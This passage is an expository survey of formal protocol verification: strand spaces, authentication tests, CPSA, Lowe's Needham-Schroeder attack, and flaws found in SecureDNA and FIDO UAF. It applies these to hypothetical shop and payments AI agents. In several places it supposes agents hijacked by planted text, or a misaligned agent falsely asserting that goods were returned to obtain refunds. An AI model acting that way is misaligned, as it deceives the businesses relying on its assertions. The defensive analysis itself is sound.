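The analyst's skill lies in choosing $S$. In the Yahalom protocol, a server distributes a session key to A and B, and B's nonce $N_b$ changes form twice. B sends the server $\{A\,N_a\,N_b\}$ under B's long-term key, the server sends A $\{B\,K\,N_a\,N_b\}$ under A's long-term key, and A sends B $\{N_b\}_K$. Let $S$ contain B's original unit and every unit that the server could make from it, with any session key. When B receives $\{N_b\}_K$, the nonce has exited $S$. A server strand cannot have taken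 the nonce out of $S$, because the server's output is still in $S$. An initiator strand must therefore have done so, provided neither long-term key is compromised.

At this point A might still hold a different session key $K'$. The Otway-Rees proof had to stop here, but the Yahalom proof can rule this out. Another outgoing test shows that $K'$ is secret. The proof then adds to $S$ all units $\{N_b\}_{K''}$ with $K'' \neq K$. If $K'$ were different from $K$, A's last message would still lie within $S$, and no role of the protocol would then take $N_b$ out of $S$. But B received $\{N_b\}_K$, so $K' = K$ and the two sides share the session key.

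Doghmi and colleagues invented an example with nested encryption. A government signs several possible commitments, encrypts each for its ambassador and sends them. The ambassador negotiates and decrypts only the commitment that fits the outcome, and the foreign government countersigns it and returns it. The first government can infer from the countersigned copy that its ambassador released that commitment. The tests of 2000 do not apply, because the signed unit is inside an encrypted one. The new incoming test applies if $S$ contains only the first government's encrypted unit.

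The completeness theorem concerns skeletons. A skeleton is the regular part of a possible execution: a finite set of regular nodes with an ordering, together with a list of keys assumed uncompromised and a list of values assumed to originate uniquely. Provided that each of the unique values originates before any other node mentions it, the theorem is an equivalence:

> A skeleton satisfies the outgoing and incoming tests if and only if some bundle contains exactly its regular nodes, in its ordering.

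One direction restates that the tests are sound. The other is new, and its main lemma is that if neither test requires another regular participant to explain a received message, the attacker can build that message from what regular participants had already sent, without guessing any of the protected values. Building every received message this way turns the skeleton into a complete execution.

This result underlies CPSA, a program that starts from one participant's strand and adds others as the tests require. In another version of the paper, Doghmi, Guttman and Thayer showed that such a search reaches each of the protocol's minimal, essentially different executions in a finite number of steps. Some protocols have infinitely many of these executions, so the full search may never end. The theorem also assumes perfect cryptography, as the model does.

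Completeness limits what the payments agent can learn from its messages. If the tests do not establish that the planning agent took part, then the payments agent sends and receives exactly the same messages in some execution where the planning agent is absent.

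## What the proofs say when a participant is dishonest

*An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* (Lowe, 1995) showed how one user of the protocol could impersonate another, seventeen years after the protocol was published. The attacker is an ordinary member of the network with his own key pair, and the attack begins when an honest participant chooses to talk to him.

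### Lowe's attack, message by message

Suppose the shop's planning agent A contacts a courier company's agent I about a parcel, and I is an insider agent. While talking to A, it opens a second run with the payments agent B in A's name. Write I(A) for I posing as A. In the original protocol, which leaves B's name out of the second message, the two runs interleave like this:

1. $A \to I:\ \{N_a, A\}_{K_I}$. The planning agent starts a normal run with the courier's agent.
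2. $I(A) \to B:\ \{N_a, A\}_{K_B}$. I decrypts the message and encrypts its contents again for B.
3. $B \to I(A):\ \{N_a, N_b\}_{K_A}$. B replies to A. I intercepts the reply but cannot read it.
4. $I \to A:\ \{N_a, N_b\}_{K_A}$. I forwards the reply unchanged.
5. $A \to I:\ \{N_b\}_{K_I}$. A decrypts the reply and returns $N_b$ to its partner, which is I.
6. $I(A) \to B:\ \{N_b\}_{K_B}$. I encrypts $N_b$ for B and completes the second run.

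B now believes that it has completed a run with A. A decrypted the ciphertext for I because it looked just like the reply A was waiting for, which Lowe calls using A as an oracle. The attack also gives I both nonces. This makes it more serious, because other researchers had suggested including the nonces in later messages to show who sent them. In Lowe's example, a bank receives both nonces with an order to transfer £1,000 to I's account. A payments agent would be just as exposed to false refund requests.

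The conclusion of B's authentication test is true even during the attack, because A's strand did receive B's ciphertext in step 4 and return $N_b$ in step 5. But the test doesn't establish whom A is running the protocol with, and in the attack it is I. Lal, Jain and Chaplot (2011), in *Approaches to Formal Verification of Security Protocols*, reached the same conclusion with an older strand-space argument. They looked for the first place where $N_b$ occurs outside B's message and ruled out the attacker's operations one at a time. The remaining case was an initiator talking to an unknown party X. In Lowe's hierarchy, B gets aliveness but not weak agreement.

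The attack also shows why the choice of $K_P$ matters. Guttman and Thayer Fàbrega drew the attack as a bundle and broke the attacker's first move, from step 1 to step 2, into four strands. One emits the attacker's private key, a second uses it to decrypt A's message, a third emits B's public key, and the fourth encrypts the contents for B. The only secret involved is a key the attacker owns legitimately. An analyst who assumed every member of the network was honest, and so left every private key out of $K_P$, would never find the attack.

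Lowe's repair puts B's name in the reply, so in step 4 A would see B's name where it expects I's, and would stop. Lowe saw this as an instance of Abadi and Needham's design principle that a message should name any participant whose identity is essential to its meaning. In 1995 he could only conjecture that the repaired protocol was safe. The test-based proof later confirmed this for both sides, within the model.

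### Woo-Lam and the captured identity

A takes part in Lowe's attack, but the Woo-Lam protocol can fail even when A is switched off. The protocol is meant to let a client A prove its presence to a service B through a key server S. A and B each share a long-term symmetric key with S, and neither knows the other's key.

1. $A \to B:\ A$
2. $B \to A:\ N_b$
3. $A \to B:\ \{N_b\}_{K_{AS}}$
4. $B \to S:\ \{A\,\{N_b\}_{K_{AS}}\}_{K_{BS}}$
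5. $S \to B:\ \{N_b\}_{K_{BS}}$

B sends $N_b$ unencrypted and gets it back encrypted under $K_{BS}$, so the design looks like an incoming test. The server's answer is supposed to mean that the server found $N_b$ encrypted under A's key.

Guttman and Thayer Fábrega describe an attack that uses a captured identity C, whose key $K_{CS}$ is in $K_P$. The attacker opens two sessions with B, one as A and one as C, and B issues a nonce for each. In A's session, the attacker sends an arbitrary value in place of A's encrypted reply, which B can't check because it doesn't have A's key. In C's session, the attacker replies with $\{N_b\}_{K_{CS}}$, where $N_b$ is the nonce that B issued for A. B can't decrypt this reply either, so it adds C's name and sends everything to the server. The server decrypts $\{N_b\}_{K_{CS}}$ with C's key and returns $\{N_b\}_{K_{BS}}$. The attacker delivers this answer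 to A's session, and B accepts A. The session with C never finishes.

The flaw in Woo-Lam resembles the one in Needham-Schroeder. The server's answer contains the nonce but no client's name, so B can infer that the server processed a request but not whose request it was. Woo-Lam does not meet all the conditions of the theorems, because $\{N_b\}_{K_{BS}}$ can also appear inside a message from B to the server. Guttman and Thayer Fábrega therefore used the tests here as a guide to finding flaws, not as a proof.

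For a company with many agents, this is the more worrying of the two attacks. If the payments agent checked all its partners through such a server, an attacker could pose as the planning agent by stealing only the key of a minor agent, such as one that prints return labels.

### Four positions for an insider agent

Guttman and Thayer Fábrega divided all parties into regular participants and the attacker, and did not consider AI agents. What their theorems establish about an insider agent therefore has to be inferred from their stated assumptions, and it depends on which role the insider plays. For example, the payments agent's guarantee in the repaired protocol depends on the secrecy of A's private key.

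**A third party.** If the insider is some other agent, such as the courier's, its private key goes into $K_P$ and the guarantee still holds. Any number of such agents can cooperate in any way, because the proof requires only that $K_P$ not contain A's key. This covers agents that have no role in the protocol, but not an insider that runs a key server, because the proofs for server-based protocols assume that the server generates fresh keys and sends them only as the protocol prescribes.

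The theorem doesn't apply if an attacker has copied the private key of the planning agent, A, or if A is itself the attacker. No other proof would help, because B receives the same messages that an honest planning agent would have sent. By the strengthened tests of 2007, B can still conclude that either A took part or the attacker had A's key. This doesn't identify who acted, but it may be enough if the shop has agreed to take responsibility for anything done with its key.

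An attacker can hijack an agent without learning its private key. If the attacker's text changes only what the planning agent asks for, the agent's strand remains regular and the guarantee holds. The guarantee can fail if the agent applies its private key on request, as a language model might if it had a general decryption tool. In the strand model, learning a key and using it amount to the same thing, because the attacker can use only keys that he has. *Trust Management in Strand Spaces* (Guttman, Thayer and colleagues, 2004) describes safe keys as ones the attacker "can never learn or use". But if an agent decrypts ciphertexts for strangers, a stranger can use its key without learning it. The stranger can then have the agent open B's challenge, which makes the step "only A's initiator strand could have released $N_b$" false.

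An analyst can apply the theorems to such an agent in two ways. One is to put its key in $K_P$, but B then has no guarantee about A. The other is to describe the extra use of the key as a secondary protocol and check for disjoint encryption. A role that decrypts any ciphertext and releases the contents fails the outbound half of that condition, but a role that works only on units the primary protocol never sends might pass. Whether B can rely on A therefore depends on which software can use A's key, as well as on who has copied it.

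A misaligned planning agent that follows the protocol can satisfy every assumption of the theorem even if it falsely claims that goods were returned. The theorem's conclusion about its run with B is then true. In the model, a request for 400 dollars is a text like any other. The theorem has no term for the agent's reasons or for whether the goods came back, so it provides no evidence about either.

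### When dishonest participants add nothing new

Many insiders would not behave like the standard attacker. A company's agent might help to cheat another company but refuse to share its private key with its accomplices, and its software might let it send only messages in the protocol's format. *Dolev-Yao is no better than Machiavelli* (Syverson, Meadows and Cervesato, 2000) calls such self-interested participants Machiavellian and shows that a large class of protocols is no safer against them than against the standard attacker.

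Their argument compares the two kinds of attacker by the rules each must obey. Both can intercept messages and process them in the usual ways, but a Machiavellian attacker may send a message only if its skeleton matches one in the protocol. The skeleton is what remains when one replaces each value by its type, so that $\{N_b\}_{K_B}$ becomes "a nonce encrypted under a long-term key". Two attackers are attack-equivalent if either can construct every message that the other could get an honest participant to accept. The proof has two main steps:

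- Several Dolev-Yao attackers can do no more than one attacker who starts with all their knowledge combined.
- Honest participants reject any message with the wrong skeleton. Only the attacker himself could use such a message, so he can do without it.

A group of Dolev-Yao attackers is therefore no stronger than a single dishonest participant who sends well-formed messages. In Lowe's attack, the dishonest participant I never reveals its private key and sends only well-formed messages, so a filter that checks the format of an agent's messages would have let them all through.

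The proof assumes that the protocol never transmits long-term keys, even encrypted, and that participants can tell long-term keys from short-term secrets. It also assumes that they know the full type structure of every message they accept, including parts they cannot decrypt. Syverson and colleagues admitted that this last condition is unrealistic and expected that a subtler definition of equivalence could remove it. The single dishonest participant in the proof has the combined knowledge of all the attackers it replaces, including their keys. The theorem therefore justifies modelling one attacker instead of many, but an agent with only its own key is less dangerous than fifty agents working together.

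### Degrees of key compromise

The analyses so far treat a participant as either honest throughout or under the attacker's control from the start. Basin and Cremers (2010), in *Modeling and Analyzing Security in the Presence of Compromising Adversaries*, objected that this hides real differences between protocols and makes it impossible to show any benefit from keeping a long-term key in a tamper-proof module. In their framework, the attacker starts with no private keys and obtains secrets through separate rules, each specifying the kind of secret, its owner and when he may learn it.

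The rules refer to one run by one participant, whose guarantee is in question. If that is the payments agent's run with the planning agent, the rules for long-term keys are these:

| Whose long-term keys the attacker may learn | When | Where the rule comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Those of any agent other than A and B | At any time | Standard practice since Lowe's attack |
| B's own | At any time | Key compromise impersonation, in which the attacker uses B's key to deceive B |
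| Anyone's | After B's run has ended | Perfect forward secrecy, which keeps old session keys secret |
| Anyone's | After B's run has ended, if A has finished a matching run | A weaker form of forward secrecy |

Three more rules let the attacker learn short-term secrets: the session keys of other runs, the working state of other unfinished runs, and the random values that a run generated. The first two rules don't apply to the partner's matching run, because the two sides share some secrets on purpose.

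The rule for working state reflects how people build systems. In one of Basin and Cremers's examples, a hardware module performs encryption and signing while everything else happens in ordinary memory, so long-term keys are better protected than session keys and intermediate results. An AI agent could similarly keep its private key in a module and its session key somewhere the language model can read it. An attacker who hijacked the model might extract the session key but not the private key. The older all-or-nothing treatment could not represent that difference.

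Basin and Cremers built the rules into Scyther, an automatic protocol checker. It rediscovered many known attacks and found a new one on HMQV, a key-agreement protocol they considered state of the art. All their rules give the attacker more information, but none lets him direct a participant to use a key that stays in its module, as he can with a hijacked agent. An analyst can cover that case by letting the attacker learn the key outright. This is safe but pessimistic, because a hijacked agent may do only some of what an attacker with the key could do.

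### Losing one's own key

In *Actor Key Compromise*, Basin, Cremers and Horvat (2014) studied what a participant can still believe after its own key has leaked. They listed weak key generation, poor storage, subpoena and coercion among the possible causes, and identified conditions under which the participant can and cannot still communicate securely with others.

The repaired Needham-Schroeder protocol is only partly resilient to compromised keys. Its proofs showed that a payments agent that loses its key can still authenticate the planning agent but can't keep the session key secret. They also showed that an attacker with the planning agent's key can replace $N_b$ in B's reply with his own nonce.

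In the talk slides *Real-world verification*, Horvat (2017) describes a repair that needs only a hash function, which turns any input into a short value that nobody can reverse. Let $h$ and $h'$ be two such functions.

1. $A \to B:\ \{A, N_a\}_{K_B}$
2. $B \to A:\ \{B, h(N_a, N_b), N_b\}_{K_A}$
3. $A \to B:\ h(N_b)$

The two sides use $h'(N_a, N_b)$ as their session key, and an attacker who has one side's private key still lacks one of the two nonces needed to compute it. With A's key, he can read $N_b$ in the second message but not $N_a$, which is sent only under B's public key. He also cannot replace $N_b$ with another nonce $N_b'$ without A noticing, because he cannot compute $h(N_a, N_b')$. Hashing $N_a$ alone would not have been enough, because he could have kept $h(N_a)$ and changed the nonce beside it. With B's key, he learns $N_a$ but not $N_b$, which now leaves B only under A's public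 key and returns only as a hash.

Horvat reported fixes for five vulnerable protocols, including the repaired Needham-Schroeder protocol and two modes of TLS. The team also verified that the transport layer of SSH, the remote login protocol, and one mutually authenticated mode of TLS were already resilient. The strongest attacker in these analyses had every long-term key except the intended peer's.

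Some designs cannot be fixed in this way. If a protocol uses only symmetric encryption and hashing, and participants first send each fresh value where a holder of the right keys can read it, then a participant whose keys have been stolen cannot even establish that its partner is alive. In outline, this is because the same symmetric key both encrypts and decrypts, so a thief with the payments agent's copy of a shared key can encrypt anything the planning agent could encrypt with it. Horvat noted that every protocol in Part 2 of ISO/IEC 11770, an international standard for key management, is vulnerable in this way. The result is a reason for two companies to choose public-key cryptography over a shared secret for their agents' credentials. With a shared secret, a thief who breaks into the payments company can impersonate the shop's agent to the payments agent.

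Even after an attacker has had a *peer's* secrets, a participant can under certain conditions regain guarantees about that peer, which researchers call post-compromise security. *Automatically Detecting the Misuse of Secrets* (Milner, Cremers and colleagues, 2017) develops protocols that detect the misuse of a key or password without false alarms. The attackers it considers include malicious agents, agents under temporary or permanent compromise, and clones. A second planning agent running on a thief's server seems to be a clone in this sense. A service that detects misuse could revoke the key automatically.

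### Participants who cheat separately

Merging all dishonest participants into one attacker is convenient, but it assumes that they cooperate. In the general attacker model, any participant may break the protocol for its own benefit, and none needs to share what it learns. This model suits business between companies, whose agents may distrust one another without conspiring. It also suits non-repudiation protocols, which aim to stop a participant from later denying what it sent or received. In these protocols, the likely cheat is the other party to the transaction.

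In this model, Lowe's attack can expose I to a counterattack. After the six steps, I and B both know the two nonces, but A believes that it shares them only with I. If B discovers the fraud and I has an account with A, B can send A a message that contains both nonces and orders a payment from I's account. A will believe the order came from I. The standard model doesn't capture this counterattack because it has a single attacker, who has no reason to steal from himself.

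One unusual argument is that people might be able to live with a flawed protocol if victims can retaliate. Someone who can steal a sum today may refrain if the victim could steal twice as much tomorrow. The protocol's security then depends partly on what each side has to lose. This argument seems weak for hijacked agents. If an attacker has planted text that makes the courier's agent cheat, retaliation costs the courier company money and the attacker nothing. The threat of retaliation might deter a company from deploying an agent that it knows will cheat, but only if the victims can find out what happened.

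### Deciding whose assertions to rely on

*Trust Management in Strand Spaces* gives the payments agent a way to reason about the truth of a request, which none of these models does. It attaches logical formulas to the steps of a protocol. The formula on a sent message is a guarantee that the sender must establish before sending. The receiver may rely on the formula attached to a received message in later reasoning, and this formula typically records that some other participant has made an assertion. The formulas need not appear in the messages, so a participant can share different information with different partners.

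Guttman and colleagues explain the method with a purchase by money order. A customer gets a quote from a merchant and then a money order from a bank. The customer passes the money order to the merchant, who endorses it and presents it to the bank. The bank transfers the money and the merchant ships the goods. The main assertions require different amounts of trust:

| Who asserts it | Assertion | What a receiver must decide |
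|---|---|---|
| Merchant | If a bank transfers the price, the merchant will ship the goods | The customer decides whether this merchant keeps promises |
| Bank | If the customer authorizes the transfer and a payee requests it, the bank will pay | The customer and the merchant decide whether this bank is sound |
| Customer | The customer authorizes a transfer to this merchant | Nothing |
| Merchant | The merchant requests the transfer | Nothing |

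The last two assertions are self-certifying. A customer who states that it authorizes a payment has thereby authorized it, so the bank does not need to trust the customer or the merchant. In the other cases, the receiver knows only that "$P$ says $\phi$". To get from there to $\phi$, it needs a rule of its own:

$$(P \text{ says } \phi) \supset \phi$$

Each participant keeps such rules in a local theory and chooses them separately for each partner and each kind of claim. A customer might accept a merchant's promise because of past purchases, and a merchant might accept money orders from a list of reputable banks.

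The role of the protocol is to make sure that the assertions were in fact made by the right participants. Guttman and colleagues call an annotated protocol sound if, in every execution that meets the assumptions about keys and nonces, every formula $\rho_n$ that a regular participant relies on at a step $n$ follows from

$$\{\, P_m \text{ says } \gamma_m \;:\; m \prec n \,\}$$

Here $m$ ranges over earlier sending steps by regular participants, $P_m$ is the participant that took step $m$, and $\gamma_m$ is what $P_m$ guarantees at that step. The soundness proof for the money-order protocol uses authentication tests to identify the earlier steps and show that the values match. The tests also limit how old an assertion can be, which matters because goods sell out and a bank will not hold a customer's funds forever.

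Removing the merchant's name from the quote reintroduces Lowe's flaw. The customer can then authorize a payment to a dishonest merchant $M'$ while an honest merchant $M$ relies on an authorization to pay $M$ that the customer never gave. Guttman and colleagues describe how $M'$ could profit if the customer qualifies for a discount from $M$ but has gone to $M'$. Posing as the customer, $M'$ orders enough discounted goods from $M$ to match the sum the customer expects to pay. It then delivers what the customer ordered and keeps the rest.

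In the refund example, the method separates two statements in the planning agent's message. "The shop requests a refund" is self-certifying, and a sound protocol lets the payments agent take it as true. The payments agent learns only that the planning agent asserted "The customer returned the goods", which is not self-certifying, so it must use its own policy to decide whether to accept the claim. It might accept the planning agent's assertion for refunds below 50 dollars and ask for one from the warehouse above that.

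The method needs two kinds of assumption. Soundness, like authentication, depends on assumptions about keys and nonces. In the money-order protocol, for instance, the bank's guarantee assumes that the attacker has neither the customer's and merchant's private keys nor the bank's signing key. The second kind of assumption concerns what happens inside each participant. Guttman and colleagues suppose that a regular participant derives its guarantee from its local theory and the assertions it has received, and stops if it cannot. They call soundness a horizontal condition, because it concerns the messages that link different strands, and this rule of conduct a vertical one.

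An insider agent can violate the vertical condition while still satisfying the horizontal one. A misaligned planning agent may assert without grounds that goods came back, and a hijacked agent may say whatever an attacker instructed it to say in planted text. Soundness still lets the payments agent conclude that the planning agent made the assertion, but the payments agent no longer has good reason to believe the assertion. A language model does not derive its statements from a fixed logical theory, so even when it is honest, its partners have no proof that it follows the rule. Guttman and colleagues were considering ordinary software, perhaps running on machines with a security chip that protects keys and reports which software is loaded, an early form of attestation.

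Guttman and colleagues also noticed that a receiver's trust in an assertion may depend on where it came from. The payments agent might trust the planning agent's own records but not information the planning agent received from others. They proposed listing the possible executions of a protocol to find out which other participants could have contributed to a claim. Such a list covers only contributions that arrive through the protocol. A customer's complaint reaches the planning agent by email, so the list would omit the customer.

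## Machine-checked analyses of protocols in use

An analyst can apply authentication tests by hand to a three-message protocol. But protocols in commercial use often run inside other protocols and involve certificates, tokens and several kinds of server, so an analyst working by hand is likely to miss some cases. The Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer (CPSA) applies the tests automatically. In 2025, researchers published CPSA analyses of a screening service for DNA orders and a standard for logging in without passwords. The service and the standard both had a flaw, much like the one Lowe found in 1995, that left the server unable to verify which client it was communicating with.

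### How CPSA searches

*The Shapes of Bundles* (Doghmi, Guttman and Thayer, 2004) describes protocol analysis as a search from one participant's "point of view". The user specifies the protocol's roles and picks one strand that has run, such as the payments agent's. The program then works out which other honest participants must have taken part. It outputs a set of shapes, the minimal, essentially different executions that contain the starting strand. A shape lists only regular (honest) strands, and the attacker may act between them.

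The search builds up skeletons, which are the regular parts of possible executions. At each stage, the program looks for a received message that the attacker could not have built from what regular participants had sent by then. Such a message is an unsolved test. Doghmi, Guttman and Thayer, in *Skeletons and the Shapes of Bundles*, proved that three kinds of step are enough to reach every complete execution that fits the skeleton:

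- **Merge two values.** Two names or nonces that the skeleton treats as different may be the same.
- **Add a regular strand.** Some role in the protocol may change the tested value in the way the message requires.
- **Suppose that a key has leaked.** The program adds a "listener" strand that receives the key unprotected. If the user has assumed that the key is safe, no execution can contain this strand, and the program abandons the branch.

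In the original Needham-Schroeder protocol, suppose B has completed its strand, A's private key is safe and $N_b$ is fresh. Anyone could have produced the first message B receives, since it is encrypted with B's public key. The last message needs an explanation, because $N_b$ left B only inside $\{N_a, N_b\}_{K_A}$ and came back inside $\{N_b\}_{K_B}$. Only A can decrypt $\{N_a, N_b\}_{K_A}$, so the search adds an initiator strand for A, whose partner is some participant $C$. Every message is then explained, and the search stops with a single shape.

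That shape covers both the intended run, where $C$ is B, and Lowe's attack, where $C$ is someone whose private key the attacker holds. A protocol with only one shape can therefore still be flawed, so the user has to check whether the names and values in the shape match. The repaired protocol also has one shape from B's side, and in that shape they match. Otway-Rees has four shapes.

The user must state which keys the attacker does not have and which values are fresh. An assumption can apply to one strand or to every instance of a role. For the Yahalom protocol, Doghmi and colleagues attached assumptions only to the key server's role: the attacker does not have its clients' long-term keys, and each session key is fresh.

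Careless use of role assumptions can hide an attack. Doghmi and colleagues noted that the original Needham-Schroeder protocol achieves its goals if each role includes the assumption that its chosen partner's private key is safe.

When a CPSA run finishes, its shapes account for every execution the model allows, with any number of simultaneous sessions. A goal that holds in all the shapes is proved, and one shape that violates the goal is a potential attack. Nobody can predict how many steps a search will take, and some searches never end. An unfinished run may have found an attack, but it cannot prove that none exists.

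### SecureDNA: a server that cannot tell who is asking

SecureDNA lets companies that make synthetic DNA check orders against a secret database of hazardous sequences. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) presents the first formal analysis of its protocols. The protocols involve no AI agents, but the main attack requires a dishonest server with valid credentials, a position close to that of an insider agent.

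The DNA company's software, called the synthesizer, disguises each sequence mathematically and sends it to several keyservers. Each keyserver applies its share of a secret key. The synthesizer combines the results into a keyed hash and sends that to a database server, which reports whether the hash is on its list. This hides the order from the servers and the list from the synthesizer. But the sequences are short, so someone could discover parts of the list by querying a great many of them. The servers therefore limit each synthesizer's queries over 24 hours, which requires knowing which synthesizer sent each query.

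The TLS connection between them authenticates only the server. SecureDNA's designers added a protocol of their own inside it, the Server Connection Establishment Protocol (SCEP), to authenticate both sides. Let $S$ be the synthesizer and $W$ a keyserver or database server. Each has a token, $T_S$ or $T_W$, which certifies its public key, and generates a nonce, $r_S$ or $r_W$. The server also issues a random cookie $\omega$, which the synthesizer must attach to its later requests. With $h$ for a hash function and $\mathrm{sig}_X$ for a signature by $X$, the messages inside the TLS connection are:

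1. $S \to W:\ r_S,\ T_S$
2. $W \to S:\ \omega,\ r_W,\ T_W,\ \mathrm{sig}_W(h(\text{“server-mutauth”}, r_S, r_W, T_W))$
3. $S \to W:\ \omega,\ \mathrm{sig}_S(h(\text{“client-mutauth”}, r_S, r_W, T_S))$

Sherman and colleagues stated one security goal for each side. Both goals require that the cookie stay secret and that $S$ and $W$ agree on each other's names, the two nonces and the cookie. For both goals, the researchers assumed that the attacker lacks the private keys of $S$, of $W$ and of the authorities that issued their tokens.

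CPSA finished its search and proved the synthesizer's goal, which follows largely from TLS. The server's goal failed completely. In some shapes the attacker learns the cookie, and no honest participant agrees with the server on the nonces and cookie. In Lowe's hierarchy, SCEP adds only aliveness to what TLS provides. The flaw is in the third message, where the synthesizer signs its own token and the two nonces but nothing that identifies the server.

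A corrupt keyserver $K'$ can exploit this when an honest synthesizer connects to it:

1. $K'$ opens a connection to an honest server $W$ and passes on the synthesizer's nonce and token as its own.
2. $W$ replies with a cookie, a nonce, its token and its signature. $K'$ forwards them all to the synthesizer.
3. The synthesizer signs the two nonces, as SCEP requires, and returns the signature to $K'$.
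4. $K'$ sends the signature to $W$, which now takes $K'$ for the synthesizer.

$K'$ can then query the database at the synthesizer's expense, up to the synthesizer's limit, and can do the same with other synthesizers. The researchers built the attack and it worked, without requiring the synthesizer's private key. The corrupt keyserver is a third party to the run between the synthesizer and $W$. The repaired Needham-Schroeder protocol keeps its guarantee against this kind of insider, but SCEP does not give the server that protection.

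The proposed repair, SCEP+, puts the cookie and both tokens into both signed hashes. In the model, the server named in the token is also the server at the other end of the TLS connection. A signature that the synthesizer makes for $K'$ therefore names $K'$, and $W$ will not accept it. CPSA proved both goals for SCEP+. The change required about five lines of code and no extra cryptographic operations, and SecureDNA adopted it in Version 1.1.0.

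SCEP+ stops a corrupt server from impersonating a synthesizer, but Sherman and colleagues pointed out that such a server could still switch off its own rate limits or return wrong answers. It could also reuse the one-time code that a customer sends to prove an exemption, because nothing ties the code to a particular request. CPSA proved the secrecy of orders from the point of view of every role, even in a model without TLS, though again assuming that the named servers' private keys were safe. Baum and colleagues had separately analyzed the underlying cryptography for the case where some keyservers are malicious.

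Authentication alone would not have made the rate limits effective. In the version that Sherman and colleagues examined, each synthesizer created its own tokens, as many as it liked, and could set the limit in each to any 64-bit number. SecureDNA's team replied that it relies mainly on monitoring with unpublished software, which it said would identify an offending server. The team has since added limits that the servers enforce. Sherman and colleagues rated the risk of the keyserver attack as low, partly because the attacker must first corrupt a server or the certificate system, but they thought it better to prevent impersonation than to rely on detecting it.

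### FIDO UAF: a signature for the wrong connection

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group whose members include Google, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, publishes the Universal Authentication Framework (UAF) to replace passwords. A user's phone or other device holds a private key, which the user unlocks with a fingerprint or PIN. To log the user in, the server sends a random challenge over TLS and the device signs it. The FIDO website listed 508 certified implementations in September 2025.

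A malicious server can forward a bank's challenge to a user who is logging in to that server, then send the user's signed answer to the bank. UAF defends against this with channel binding, in which the device also signs data that identifies the TLS connection. The standard makes channel binding optional. *Cryptographic Binding Should Not Be Optional* (Golaszewski, Sherman and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the available bindings work.

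Their attacker controls the network and at least one legitimate UAF server, with its own keys and certificates. He can also fake the identifier that the user's software uses to recognize the requesting service. He cannot extract keys from an honest user's device or interfere with communication inside it. The security goal is injective agreement on the server's name, the challenge, the service identifier and the secrets of the TLS connection. For registration, the two sides must also agree on the username.

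Every CPSA search finished. The client's goal held in every model. The server's goal depended on the binding and on how TLS established its keys, with the same result for registration and login:

| What the device signs about the connection | TLS 1.2 with RSA key exchange | TLS 1.2 with Diffie-Hellman | TLS 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| A key that the client generated | Fails | Fails | Not modelled |
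| The server's certificate, or a hash of it | Fails | Holds | Not modelled |
| A value derived from the TLS session's keys | Not modelled | Not modelled | Holds |

The server's goal holds when the signature covers either the authenticated server's identity or the TLS session itself, and both sides contribute fresh secrets to that session. A client-generated key fails the first condition because the server cannot tell whether the client has used it elsewhere or lost it to an attacker. RSA key exchange fails the second because the client alone chooses the secret from which both sides compute their keys. Diffie-Hellman meets the second condition because each side contributes a secret value. Golaszewski and colleagues recommended the TLS 1.3 option because it binds the signature to one session and not just to the two endpoints, although UAF did not officially support it.

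The researchers also attacked eBay's open-source, FIDO-certified UAF server, which used no channel binding. Their malicious server first registered an honest user's device with the eBay server, under the attacker's control, then logged in by forwarding challenges to the user. The attack assumed that the user chose to connect to the malicious server and that the attacker controlled a subdomain of the real one. The researchers notified the maintainers in August 2023 but got no reply. eBay appears to have abandoned the project.

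FIDO made the protection optional because many clients did not support channel binding and many organizations inspect their traffic through a proxy, which ends the user's TLS connection and opens another to the server. Even a correct binding then refers to the user's connection to the proxy and does not match the server's connection. UAF lets servers accept such mismatches, but a server that does so may also accept one caused by an attacker.

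### What TLS leaves to the protocol above it

A2A and MCP also rely on TLS to protect their connections. Golaszewski and colleagues verified the secrecy and authentication properties of their TLS 1.2 and 1.3 models before adding UAF, and their results agreed with earlier formal analyses, including one by Cremers, Horvat and others of TLS 1.3 while it was still being designed. The models let the attacker run servers with valid certificates, but not hold the private keys of the server in question or of the authority that certified it. Under those assumptions, a client can rely on the identity of the server it reaches, so a planning agent can be sure it has connected to the payments agent even if other companies' servers are corrupt.

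The payments agent needs more than ordinary TLS to authenticate its client, and the protocols that SecureDNA and UAF added for this purpose both failed. Sherman and colleagues would have preferred SecureDNA to use mutual TLS, in which the client also presents a certificate, instead of designing its own protocol. SecureDNA's team had avoided standard certificates because they were complex and had limited support in the programming language Rust. OAuth, the web standard that agents use to obtain access tokens, has an option to bind a token to the client's certificate, so that a stolen token is of little use without the matching private key.

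### StrandsRocq: checking the proofs themselves

CPSA produces its own proofs, so users have to trust the program and the theory behind it. With a proof assistant, a person writes the proof in a formal language, and a small, well-studied program checks every step. *StrandsRocq* (Busi, Focardi and Luccio, 2025) puts the original strand space model into the proof assistant Rocq, formerly Coq. It mechanizes the older proof method, which looks for the first node where a dangerous value appears, rather than the authentication tests. Li and Pang had earlier used another proof assistant for a modified version of the model based on the tests.

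The mechanized proof of Needham-Schroeder-Lowe confirmed that the protocol is secure in the model, but it also revealed two errors in the original pen-and-paper proofs. Both had remained in one of the field's best-known papers for more than 25 years. One lemma relied on a condition that its set of nodes did not meet, although its conclusion was still true. The proof that the initiator's nonce stays secret was only a sketch, and its central claim was false in some cases, such as when an initiator receives its own nonce back as the responder's. Busi and colleagues weakened the claim to make it true and could still prove secrecy.

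They also verified several versions of a two-message protocol based on an international standard. A sends both names and a nonce, and B returns the nonce and A's name encrypted under their shared key. The proof of non-injective agreement requires the key to be secret, but only injective agreement requires the nonce to be fresh. If B leaves A's name out of the reply, the proof fails in the case where A has answered its own challenge, which is the known attack.

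Busi and colleagues' treatment of the attacker may be useful for insider agents. They defined a "maximal penetrator" by what he cannot do, whereas the usual model lists what the attacker can do. For the two-message protocol, he can neither produce the shared key nor encrypt with it unless he has received it unprotected. Agreement holds even though he can do anything else, including decrypt messages without the key. Other participants who use different keys count as part of this attacker, whatever else they do, so one can add a second protocol without a new proof. Listing everything an AI agent might do is hard, but a proof of this kind requires only a short list of things it must be unable to do.

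The most complex case was a set of rules for hardware modules that store keys and use some of them to encrypt others for export. Busi and colleagues checked an earlier theorem that identifies which keys can never leak, removed an unnecessary condition and made the analysis more precise. This let them prove the security of a policy that the earlier analysis could not approve. They also tried Tamarin, an automatic tool, which could verify particular policies but worked less well as the policies grew.

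### Expert work and running code

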